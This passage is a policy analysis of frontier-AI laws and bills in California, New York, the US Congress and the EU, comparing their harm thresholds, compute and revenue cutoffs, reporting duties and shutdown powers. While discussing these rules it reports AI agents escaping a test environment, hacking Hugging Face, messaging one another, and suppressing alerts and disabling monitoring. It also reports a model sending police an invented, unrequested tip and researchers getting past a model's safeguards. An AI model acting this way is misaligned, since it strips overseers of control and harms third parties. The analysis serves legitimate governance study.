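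Two objections to the list are that it would burden developers and that it would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer the first by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most demanding things on it. They answer the second by saying that evidence-based policy is working as it should if the information persuades legislators to go further. Both answers are convincing for registration and incident reports, but less so for independent assessments, which require skilled people and may delay a release. The two kinds of rule can also be hard to tell apart. Hiring a verifier under the FRONTIER Act looks like a process duty, but the verifier then decides whether the developer's safeguards are acceptable.

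The two camps are closer than they sound. The seventeen academics reserved their high standard for policies that are hard to reverse, while Casper and colleagues want to start with policies that are easy to reverse. Neither position supports waiting for a disaster before acting. The incidents of 2026 also support the view that getting evidence depends on making someone look for it, since Anthropic found its agents' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

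A reasonable standard of proof would therefore rise with the burden of the rule. A plausible danger is enough to justify requiring five rich companies to report their incidents. Compulsory safeguards that slow down honest users need trials or tests showing that the model adds real risk and that the safeguards reduce it. An order to stop training or selling a model needs strong evidence about that particular model, and the order should lapse unless officials justify it again. Under the FRONTIER bill, for example, a final emergency order expires after 90 days, and the Secretary of Commerce can renew it only on a new finding.

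Supporters of information rules tend to leave out the cost of reading the information. King notes that an earlier draft of the bill would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal centre that develops tests for advanced AI. The version introduced in July appropriates nothing, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, and gives the office that receives the incident reports no power to demand documents. A government that collects reports but cannot investigate them will still have too little evidence when it has to decide on more drastic measures.

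## Turning a harm into a legal definition and a threshold

Once a regulator decides that a rule is worth the burden it imposes, someone has to define which harms and companies it covers. Courts need a definite answer about whether the rule applies, but evidence comes in degrees, so legislators choose thresholds and definitions that the evidence only loosely supports. A few words in a definition can determine whether a company must disclose that its own AI agents attacked a third party.

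American legislators have mostly copied California, whose *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to another law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. The federal FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would displace closely related state laws. Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among them.

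The EU's AI Act instead sets broad duties for general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, companies have an incentive to sign the Code because regulators presume that those following it comply with the Act.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
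|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | Bill introduced in July 2026 | In force; the Code is voluntary |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Same | Same | No figure; large-scale effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society |
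| Kinds of harm | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Same | Similar, but adds cyber weapons and drops "expert-level" | The same weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; other large-scale risks the company identifies |
| Exclusions | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute | Same, plus falls in share value | Same as New York | Military uses; most research and testing before release |
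| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Same, if connected to New York | Same, if in interstate or foreign commerce | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | Same | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Every provider of a covered model |

South Korea and China use other criteria to decide what their rules cover. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, attaches safety duties to a compute threshold, which its enforcement decree sets at 10^26 operations, but it sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage. China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI forbid content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, and they require a security assessment of services that could sway public opinion. They apply only to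 services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The American texts count deaths and serious injuries together, so an accident that killed 30 people and badly injured 25 would meet the threshold. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a July 2025 draft of SB 53 set the figure at more than 100 people, with the same $1 billion threshold for property damage. No experiment could show which figure is right. A trial may establish that a model helps someone make a pathogen, but not whether there would be 51 victims or 101, and the epidemics that worry biologists would easily exceed both figures.

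Lowering the death threshold from 101 to 51 changed how the law weighs lives against property. The Department of Transportation values a life at $13 million, which puts 101 deaths at about $1.3 billion and 51 at about $660 million. By that measure, a deadly accident had to be worse than a purely financial one to count as catastrophic under the draft, but it can be less bad under the final act. The final version is probably closer to what most voters would want.

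The definition is much vaguer about likelihood. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but the definition doesn't specify a probability for either. A one-in-a-hundred yearly chance that a model helps to kill 10,000 people is surely material, while a one-in-a-million chance probably isn't. Between those, the developer makes the first judgement, because it chooses the capability thresholds in its own framework. Two developers could therefore judge the same model differently without either breaking the law.

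A threshold set in dollars also raises the question of whether a fall in share value counts. Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion has an embarrassing incident and its shares fall by 1 percent. Its shareholders lose $5 billion, five times the $1 billion threshold, although no physical property has been damaged and nothing has been stolen. SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible" and doesn't exclude falls in share value, so a lawyer could argue that the shareholders have suffered a loss of property. The company would reply that they still own the same shares, which is the better reading. New York's act and the federal bill, which came later, avoid the dispute by explicitly excluding falls in the value of shares.

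### Hacking with a person in charge

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk seems to exclude cyberattacks that people supervise, however much damage they do. In its list of dangerous conduct, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to write ransomware, checks the model's work at every step and does $2 billion of damage. The attack fails that condition because the gang supervised it. The rest of the list doesn't appear to cover it either, because the model evaded nobody's control and the clause on expert-level help mentions only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

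The final act's wording deals better with an AI agent that hacks on its own than with a person who uses one to hack. The July 2025 draft would have covered both, since its list of dangerous capabilities included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final act's findings still list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers. But hacking is the malicious use with the best evidence, and much of that evidence concerns people who direct a model as they go.

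It is debatable how much oversight counts as "meaningful". In AISI's Zero Energy test, the models received a high-level goal and did the rest themselves. A criminal who gave a model such a goal and left it alone would probably have exercised no meaningful oversight. One who approved the next step every few hours might have, but it would be odd if those approvals made the attack less of a catastrophe.

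The U.S. House of Representatives bill fills part of the gap by adding "cyber weapon" to the clause on weapons, but it doesn't define the term. Presumably, malware that shuts down a power grid would qualify and a convincing phishing email would not, but it is unclear whether ordinary ransomware would. The bill also removes the requirement that the help be "expert-level". Prosecutors would therefore not have to argue about how good an expert is, and the bill could cover a model that gives an attacker one simple but crucial piece of help.

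### A single incident

The single-incident condition excludes slow and scattered harm, such as lost earnings across a profession or a series of separate suicides. This is defensible, because without some condition that ties the harm together, a product could meet the threshold just by being widely used. A product with hundreds of millions of users will eventually have some connection with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Any large car manufacturer would pass that number every year.

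The condition also excludes some harm that is fast and deliberate. If a group used agents to commit 10,000 frauds of $150,000 each, the victims would lose $1.5 billion. The July 2025 draft would have counted this, because it covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Under the final wording, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the 10,000 frauds were one incident. That would be easier to argue for a self-spreading program that damaged 10,000 companies, because somebody released it once.

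The same question led to an expensive insurance dispute after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought in court over whether the two plane strikes were one occurrence or two. Juries reached different answers under different policies. AI agents make the question harder, because a hundred copies of the same model can attack a hundred targets at once without a common plan. The attacks share a cause, the same flaw in the same model, but the act doesn't mention causes. Restoring the draft's phrase would be simple. A regulator that wanted to cover organised campaigns without covering every widely used product could also count harms together only when they come from one person's plan or one defect in one model.

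EU law has no such condition. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by whether its effects can spread at scale, so harm spread across many people is a major part of the definition.

### Information that people could find anyway

SB 53 writes marginal risk into law by excluding public information. A developer need not treat a model's output as a catastrophic risk if the public can get the information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore compare its model with a textbook or a search engine, but not with a rival's chatbot or a downloadable open-weight model. This also prevents developers from justifying each new release by comparing it with the last one.

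The exclusion covers information, which is only one of the things a model provides. According to the Assembly committee, a search engine might lead someone to the names of deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can combine what is known and guide the user through making one. If a model builds a plan from public facts scattered over 40 scientific papers, the plan itself isn't public, and on the committee's reasoning it should not count as "substantially similar". A developer could still argue that it does, since the statute doesn't mention effort or skill. A model can also look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which is even less like anything in a library.

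The exclusion is harder to apply when a user posts a model's answer on a website, which will become more common. The information now has a public source that is not itself a foundation model. The exclusion therefore applies as written from then on, though given its purpose it shouldn't, because nobody would have posted the answer without the model. As more of the internet comes from language models, the baseline may rise despite the drafters' precaution.

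The federal bill keeps the exclusion but also limits the weapons clause to assistance "that is not publicly available", and this limit omits the words about foundation models. A developer could therefore argue that help available from any downloadable model is publicly available, and that its own model adds nothing. Kapoor and colleagues would accept that comparison as a legitimate way to ask whether restricting one more model would do any good. But as a limit on what counts as a danger at all, it lets one careless release lower the standard for everyone, which five more words in the clause would prevent.

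### Europe's fourth risk

Companies that sign the Code must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The American texts cover the first three in some form but omit harmful manipulation. California's legislators knew about that risk. The Assembly committee described studies in which chatbots were more persuasive than people, particularly when they had personal information about their audience. It also described researchers who secretly placed chatbots on Reddit to try to change users' minds. One bot posed as a Black man who criticised the Black Lives Matter movement.

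Nobody died or lost property in that experiment, so it could not count under SB 53, however many people changed their minds. This is the main argument for a separate category. A model that swung a national election by deceiving voters might do more lasting damage than one that caused a $1 billion power cut, but only the power cut would count under the dollar threshold.

The argument against regulation is that manipulation is very hard to define and measure. A campaign volunteer, a charity and a fraudster could all write the same persuasive paragraph. A test can show that people's views moved two points on a scale after a conversation, but not whether they were tricked or heard a good argument. An American regulator would also face a constitutional challenge if it punished companies for producing persuasive speech. The EU avoids some of these problems by asking companies to assess the risk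 rather than banning a type of text, but companies still have to decide what "harmful" means first.

Europe also sets no casualty figure for any of the four risks. Companies define their own levels of acceptable risk, which must be measurable and set in advance. CSET considers this a real constraint, since a company cannot adjust its tolerance when a launch date approaches. But because companies set the levels, the law doesn't specify how much harm is too much. Companies must also look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The European rules therefore cover more than the American definitions, but they leave more for companies to decide.

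### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

None of these definitions matters to a developer whose model falls below the threshold. A company can estimate in advance how much computation a training run will need. A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the fragments of words from which a model learns. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 operations. That is nine times the EU's threshold and just below California's. SB 53 also counts later training, so if the developer spends another 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the act applies.

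If a law applied only to dangerous models, deciding which models it covered would depend on the tests it was meant to require. Bommasani and colleagues compare possible thresholds by how early a company can tell whether its model meets them, how easy they are to measure and whether outsiders can check the result. A threshold based on computation does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because developers rarely publish how much computation they use.

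Computation is a good guide to capability only while developers improve models mainly by making them bigger. In his veto of SB 1047, Governor Newsom warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The Assembly committee named DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a frontier model, but R1 falls far below SB 53's threshold. DeepSeek reported that the model underlying R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. SB 53's threshold is 30 times higher, and the EU's is three times higher.

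More efficient training widens the gap each year. If the computation needed for a given ability halved annually, a hypothetical but plausible rate, an ability that took 4 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2029, half the American threshold. Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, and the committee cited a projection that some models would use 10,000 times as much computation by 2030 as in 2023. A fixed threshold would then cover more and more ordinary models while missing small ones with abilities that had seemed alarming three years earlier.

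A developer can also stay below the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one. SB 53 doesn't mention the computation that produced those answers, but the AI Act's preamble counts computation used to generate synthetic data. Neither counts the computation a model uses to answer a question, although a model that runs for an hour may solve problems that it could not solve in a minute. Narrow tools, such as the drug-design system that proposed toxic molecules, aren't covered, whatever their size.

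On paper, the EU has the best remedy for risky models that fall below a compute threshold. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate a model below that figure. It can consider the number of parameters, the quality and size of the data, test results and the number of users, including whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert it to such models. However, a company with a small model can't be sure in advance that it will escape designation, and officials have to notice risky models in time. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, but left them to later legislation.

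### Revenue thresholds, and who can change the numbers

Revenue indicates whether a developer can afford compliance staff, not what its models can do. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train a model above 10^26 operations, and have no product to sell. Under SB 53, it would be a frontier developer that had to report incidents but did not have to write a framework. The federal bill adds a spending test, but a company must meet both tests to reach each tier. A company with $3 billion of spending and $20 million of revenue over three years would therefore fall below the middle tier, which starts at $50 million of revenue.

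This gap matters because a laboratory without customers may have the most secretive research and the least commercial reason to protect its reputation. A threshold met by either high revenue or high spending would close it. Both laws do count affiliates, so a large company can't avoid them by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions through which California will shape its law for years. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier developer. The department must consider how early a company can know whether it qualifies and whether others can verify this. Only the legislature can act on the recommendations. The July 2025 draft would have let the Attorney General change the definition by regulation,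 but not to include poorer companies or those well behind the frontier. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended a way to "change the metrics altogether", but no American text gives a regulator that power.

Under the federal bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but never lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", and set each at the level that best captures the models that present catastrophic risk. This duty conflicts with the ban on lowering thresholds, because greater efficiency means that a dangerous model needs less computation, which is a reason to lower the computation threshold.

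The restriction protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its authority, and it leaves any expansion to elected politicians. It also makes sense to raise the threshold from time to time as ordinary training runs grow. But the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for the same risks, so if a small model turned out to be dangerous, the only remedy under this system would be another act of Congress. Small companies would be protected nearly as well if the regulator could lower the threshold temporarily once test results are published, with a vote in Congress required to make the change permanent.

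### The July 2026 break-in under each text

OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, broke into Hugging Face and took a limited amount of private data. Nobody was hurt. Whether OpenAI was legally required to report this depends almost entirely on how the law is worded.

| Text | Provision that comes closest | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Deceiving the developer to get round its controls | Probably not |
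| RAISE Act | Same | Probably not, even if it had been in force |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Loss of control that damages property rights | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Loss of control | Very probably |
| EU AI Act by itself | Breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property | Doubtful |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, if the models were covered |

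SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. Access to a frontier model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 victims or $1 billion of damage, and the break-in fell far short of both. Loss of control counts only if it causes "death or bodily injury", regardless of how completely OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

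That leaves deception, which doesn't require harm. The agents got round the barriers that kept them off the internet and left messages for one another. Whether they used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI is arguable, because getting past a barrier is not the same as lying to someone. The act also excludes behaviour in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but this exclusion probably does not apply because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it. Finally, the conduct must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. An official could say that it did, since agents had attacked a real company unsupervised, or that it did not, since the actual damage was small. The state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). By late August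 OpenAI itself was asking California to strengthen the act (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

The July 2025 draft would probably have led to a different result. It covered loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", and Hugging Face had lost private data and credentials. It also covered deception even if catastrophic risk had not increased.

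California instead sued OpenAI under much older laws. The state Attorney General's Office announced the suit, filed in November for allegedly misleading and endangering the public, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and nuisance. In the complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and refers to OpenAI's "loss of control". The state can hold that OpenAI lost control of its models and also that SB 53 did not require a report, because the statute covers a loss of control only when it involves an injury.

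In the EU, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, so a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot might qualify in Europe when it could not in California. The break-in fits the definition less well, because Hugging Face is important to AI developers but probably isn't critical infrastructure. If the stolen data included Europeans' personal information, the breach of their data protection rights might bring the incident within the definition, although the specific obligation would have to be identified first. The Code covers break-ins more clearly, since it asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving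 their models, including cyberattacks.

A European regulator would first have to show that European law applied to these models at all. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could say that it was testing experimental models in a closed laboratory. The regulator could answer that the test stopped being closed when the agents reached the internet, but this stretches the Act's wording, which was written for planned trials outside a laboratory. The regulator could also argue that the models were versions of products already on sale, but that would depend on facts about the models.

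The federal bill is the simplest to apply because it treats "loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured. But it doesn't define the phrase. The break-in qualifies under the UN panel's broad definition but not under the stricter one that Bengio and colleagues use, since people regained control without extreme cost. The broader definition fits the bill better because the reporting duty is meant to apply long before control becomes impossible to regain.

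But the broader meaning could cover many minor events. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip to the Philadelphia police through an online form that nobody had directed it to, and one could call this a small loss of control. An office that received a report of every such event might overlook the serious ones. OpenAI's proposal to Congress suggests a usable threshold, because it would require a warning when a model gets past an organisation's security and reaches protected systems. A definition based on unauthorised access to someone else's computer would include the attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, whether or not anyone was hurt, and would exclude a tip sent through a form on a public website.

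## Matching the duty to the harm

A duty prevents harm only if it applies while somebody can still stop that harm. A duty aimed at malicious use usually has to apply when people outside the developer get access to a model, but one aimed at malfunctions may have to apply months earlier, when the developer's own staff first run it.

The table shows which kind of harm each duty mainly addresses and where the duty appears. Two of the texts are only bills. The FRONTIER Act was still in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models.

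| Duty | Mainly answers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against harmful requests | Malicious use | EU Code; SB 53 (a description of the developer's own) |
| Checks on users | Malicious use | Kill Switch bill (suspending risky accounts) |
| Staged access | Malicious use | Voluntary, under a June 2026 executive order |
| Security for model weights | Malicious use | SB 53; EU Code; FRONTIER bill |
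| Testing before internal use | Malfunction | SB 53; FRONTIER bill |
| Monitoring | Malfunction | EU Code; FRONTIER bill (verifiers assess it) |
| Incident reporting | Malfunction | SB 53; EU Code; both bills |
| Power to stop a model | Malfunction | Both bills |
| Published framework | Both | SB 53; EU Code (a summary); FRONTIER bill |
| Independent audits | Both | FRONTIER bill; EU Code (outside testers) |
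| Whistleblower protection | Both | SB 53 |

### Keeping a model from people who would misuse it

SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. The EU's Code of Practice is more specific and sets out a cycle, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces. A company that signs the Code first identifies the large-scale risks from its model and writes scenarios of how each could arise. It analyses the risks using model tests and other evidence, and compares the results with limits it has already set. If a risk is above the limit, the company adds safeguards and repeats the cycle, or does not proceed. The analysis must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, in numbers or in words. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by a contributor to the Code, calls this a major advance, because companies had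 typically compared test scores with capability thresholds and stopped there.

None of the American texts requires a developer to find out who its customers are. The Kill Switch bill comes closest, since a company would have to be able to suspend any account that the company or the government identified as a risk, but this would help only after a user had aroused suspicion.

After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department responded in June 2026 with export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month. With better records of its users, Anthropic might have kept serving its American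 customers. But identity checks take some privacy from honest users, and a criminal can still buy access from an illegal reseller.

In staged access, a developer gives a model to a few trusted users before selling it to everyone. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to volunteer their models for cyber testing, with access up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The FRONTIER bill would allow staged access but not require it. A developer that first supplied a model in confidence for security reasons could send its report to the Commerce Department and delay publishing it. Network defenders could then start work before criminals knew what the model could do.

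All these measures fail if a thief copies the weights. SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill require large developers to describe how they secure weights they haven't released. The Code also requires a company to say which attackers, including its own staff, its security is meant to stop. A company can skip the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model.

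### Keeping a model under control

User safeguards do little about a malfunction during development. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the state's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company puts protections into its public models but "deliberately omits or removes" them during training and experiments. This can be justified, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But the model is then most dangerous inside the company, before the duties that apply at release have begun.

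SB 53's transparency report shows the problem. It is due when a developer makes a new model available to outsiders, not counting outside testers. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so it needed no report. Even a perfect report on the finished product would have described safeguards that the test version lacked. The Code has a similar gap, because companies file their main report before putting a model on the market. AI Frontiers points out that the Code doesn't cover models trained and used only for internal research.

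SB 53 has two duties for internal use. A large developer's framework must cover how it reviews risk before using a model "extensively internally", and the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months. Both duties are loose, because a developer could argue that a few weeks of testing an unfinished model isn't extensive use, and it can replace the quarterly timetable with any other reasonable one simply by telling the state in writing. The FRONTIER bill drops the word "extensively" and allows a different timetable only if the Commerce Department agrees. Even so, quarterly summaries are too infrequent to warn anyone about an attack that is over within days.

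Incident reports are due sooner, and what triggers the deadline matters as much as its length. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER bill would give them 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This would make it harder for a company to say that one team knew but the managers did not. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents getting unauthorised internet access. If that was a loss of control, the bill would have required a report by about the start of June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials would still have had to read the report and ask questions.

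Reporting also depends on monitoring, which can fail. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A duty to monitor is therefore much less useful unless someone also checks that the monitor works on a model that tries to avoid it. The FRONTIER bill's verifiers would assess risk monitoring, but only at the very largest developers.

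### Powers to stop a model

SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would lapse after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there was no time. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

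The Kill Switch bill would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but only after an incident. The incident could be a loss of control, a model hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records for investigators. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. The maximum fine for defying an order would be $20 million a day.

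Lieu cited that summer's hacks by AI agents as a reason to pass the bill, but the bill might not cover those hacks. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped. It would be simpler to limit the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

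The two bills could also conflict. The FRONTIER bill would make its own emergency order the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both as written, a company could challenge a Homeland Security order on that ground, and the court case might outlast the emergency.

A government order would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack ended on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert. The technical ability to stop a model is probably more valuable than the legal power to order a shutdown, since a company's staff can act within minutes of noticing trouble. Switching off a model that hospitals or power companies rely on could cause harm, so the Kill Switch bill directs officials to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers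 to an earlier version.

Shutting down a model is a poor response to most malicious use, because it would take the model away from millions of honest users when suspending one criminal's account might be enough. A shutdown makes more sense when many people have learned to defeat the same safeguard and the developer needs time to repair it.

### Duties that answer both grounds

A published framework can cover both a terrorist's request and an escaped agent. But SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little. A promise to "test for dangerous capabilities" is much harder to break than a promise to run particular tests every month. The developer may also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The FRONTIER bill's minimum requirements would limit how vague a framework could be.

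Audits make the promises harder to ignore. Under the FRONTIER bill, a large developer's annual auditor would see unredacted records, and the auditor's fee could not depend on its findings. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. The licensed verifiers for the very largest companies would also have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so the Secretary would not have to rely on the company for a warning. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but the developer could comply by describing very little.

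Employees may notice problems that an auditor misses. SB 53 protects those who report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but not proof. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. If a worker shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

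These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. A safety researcher would qualify, but an engineer on another team who came across the agents' messages to one another probably would not, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The official summary of the FRONTIER bill has no whistleblower section, although the June draft that preceded the bill did, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The omission is hard to justify, because whistleblowing places almost no burden on a careful developer.

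### Evidence that the duties work

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and there is little evidence on whether developers follow their frameworks. In July 2025, AI Frontiers found that no company's framework fully covered all four of the Code's main risks. Meta's, for example, left out loss of control. The Future of Life Institute assesses nine leading AI companies, and after the Hugging Face break-in the public broadcaster KQED reported the institute's warning that many were quietly retreating from their safety commitments. Neither source measured compliance with SB 53, and the act does not assign that task to an independent auditor.

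At first, outsiders could not tell which companies the law covered. In late January 2026, OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Others may well have qualified without disclosing it. The FRONTIER bill would create a public register of large developers, so outsiders would at least know which companies owe the duties.

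Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, meant to produce evidence for later policy. By that standard, its reporting duty performed poorly in its first year. The OpenAI attack fell below the reporting threshold, so the details came from OpenAI and outside investigators, as the news site Mission Local noted. The Office of Emergency Services may have received other reports, but any would be confidential, and its first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027.

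The most prominent enforcement so far relies on older law. California opened an investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued on 16 November. Boone reports that it wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

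Four advocacy groups had sued five AI companies four days earlier, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, so private groups must sue under another law. If either suit succeeds, it will be evidence that general law can address a malfunction after it happens, but it will provide little evidence about whether SB 53 prevents one.

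SB 53's penalties are also small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. AI Frontiers doubts that even fines this large will deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. The FRONTIER bill's $1 million penalty would apply to each day of a violation, so a company could not treat it as a one-time fee for ignoring the law.

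There is more evidence about safeguards, but it is mixed. Claude's safeguards stopped most of one hacker's openly malicious requests but were less reliable against disguised ones. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. Safeguards seem to stop careless criminals better than determined ones. That prevents some harm, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on refusals alone where a single success could kill thousands of people.

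### Open-weight models

Most of these duties depend on the developer still controlling the model. Once its weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't suspend users' accounts or shut the model down. The surveillance platform in Mali, for example, kept operating after Anthropic banned it because it ran on locally installed models.

The laws deal with open-weight models mostly by letting duties end once the weights are public. SB 53 requires security only for unreleased weights, and the Code's security commitment stops at release. Lieu said that the Kill Switch bill would not affect open-weight models as written. He called them "a difficult problem", because a developer can't repair copies that other people have already changed. The FRONTIER bill does better in one respect, because releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial modification,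 which would require a new public report on the model's risks. The report would be due no later than the release, after which the developer can't change its mind.

Supporters of special duties point out that nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. A developer that sells access through its own service can correct a mistake the next day, so it makes sense to demand more evidence from one that releases the weights. A rule could require the developer to test the model with the kinds of changes a determined user might make, because tests of the original safeguards reveal little about a copy without them. It could also require the developer to offer the model through its own service for some months first. If misuse appeared during that time, the developer could still withhold the weights.

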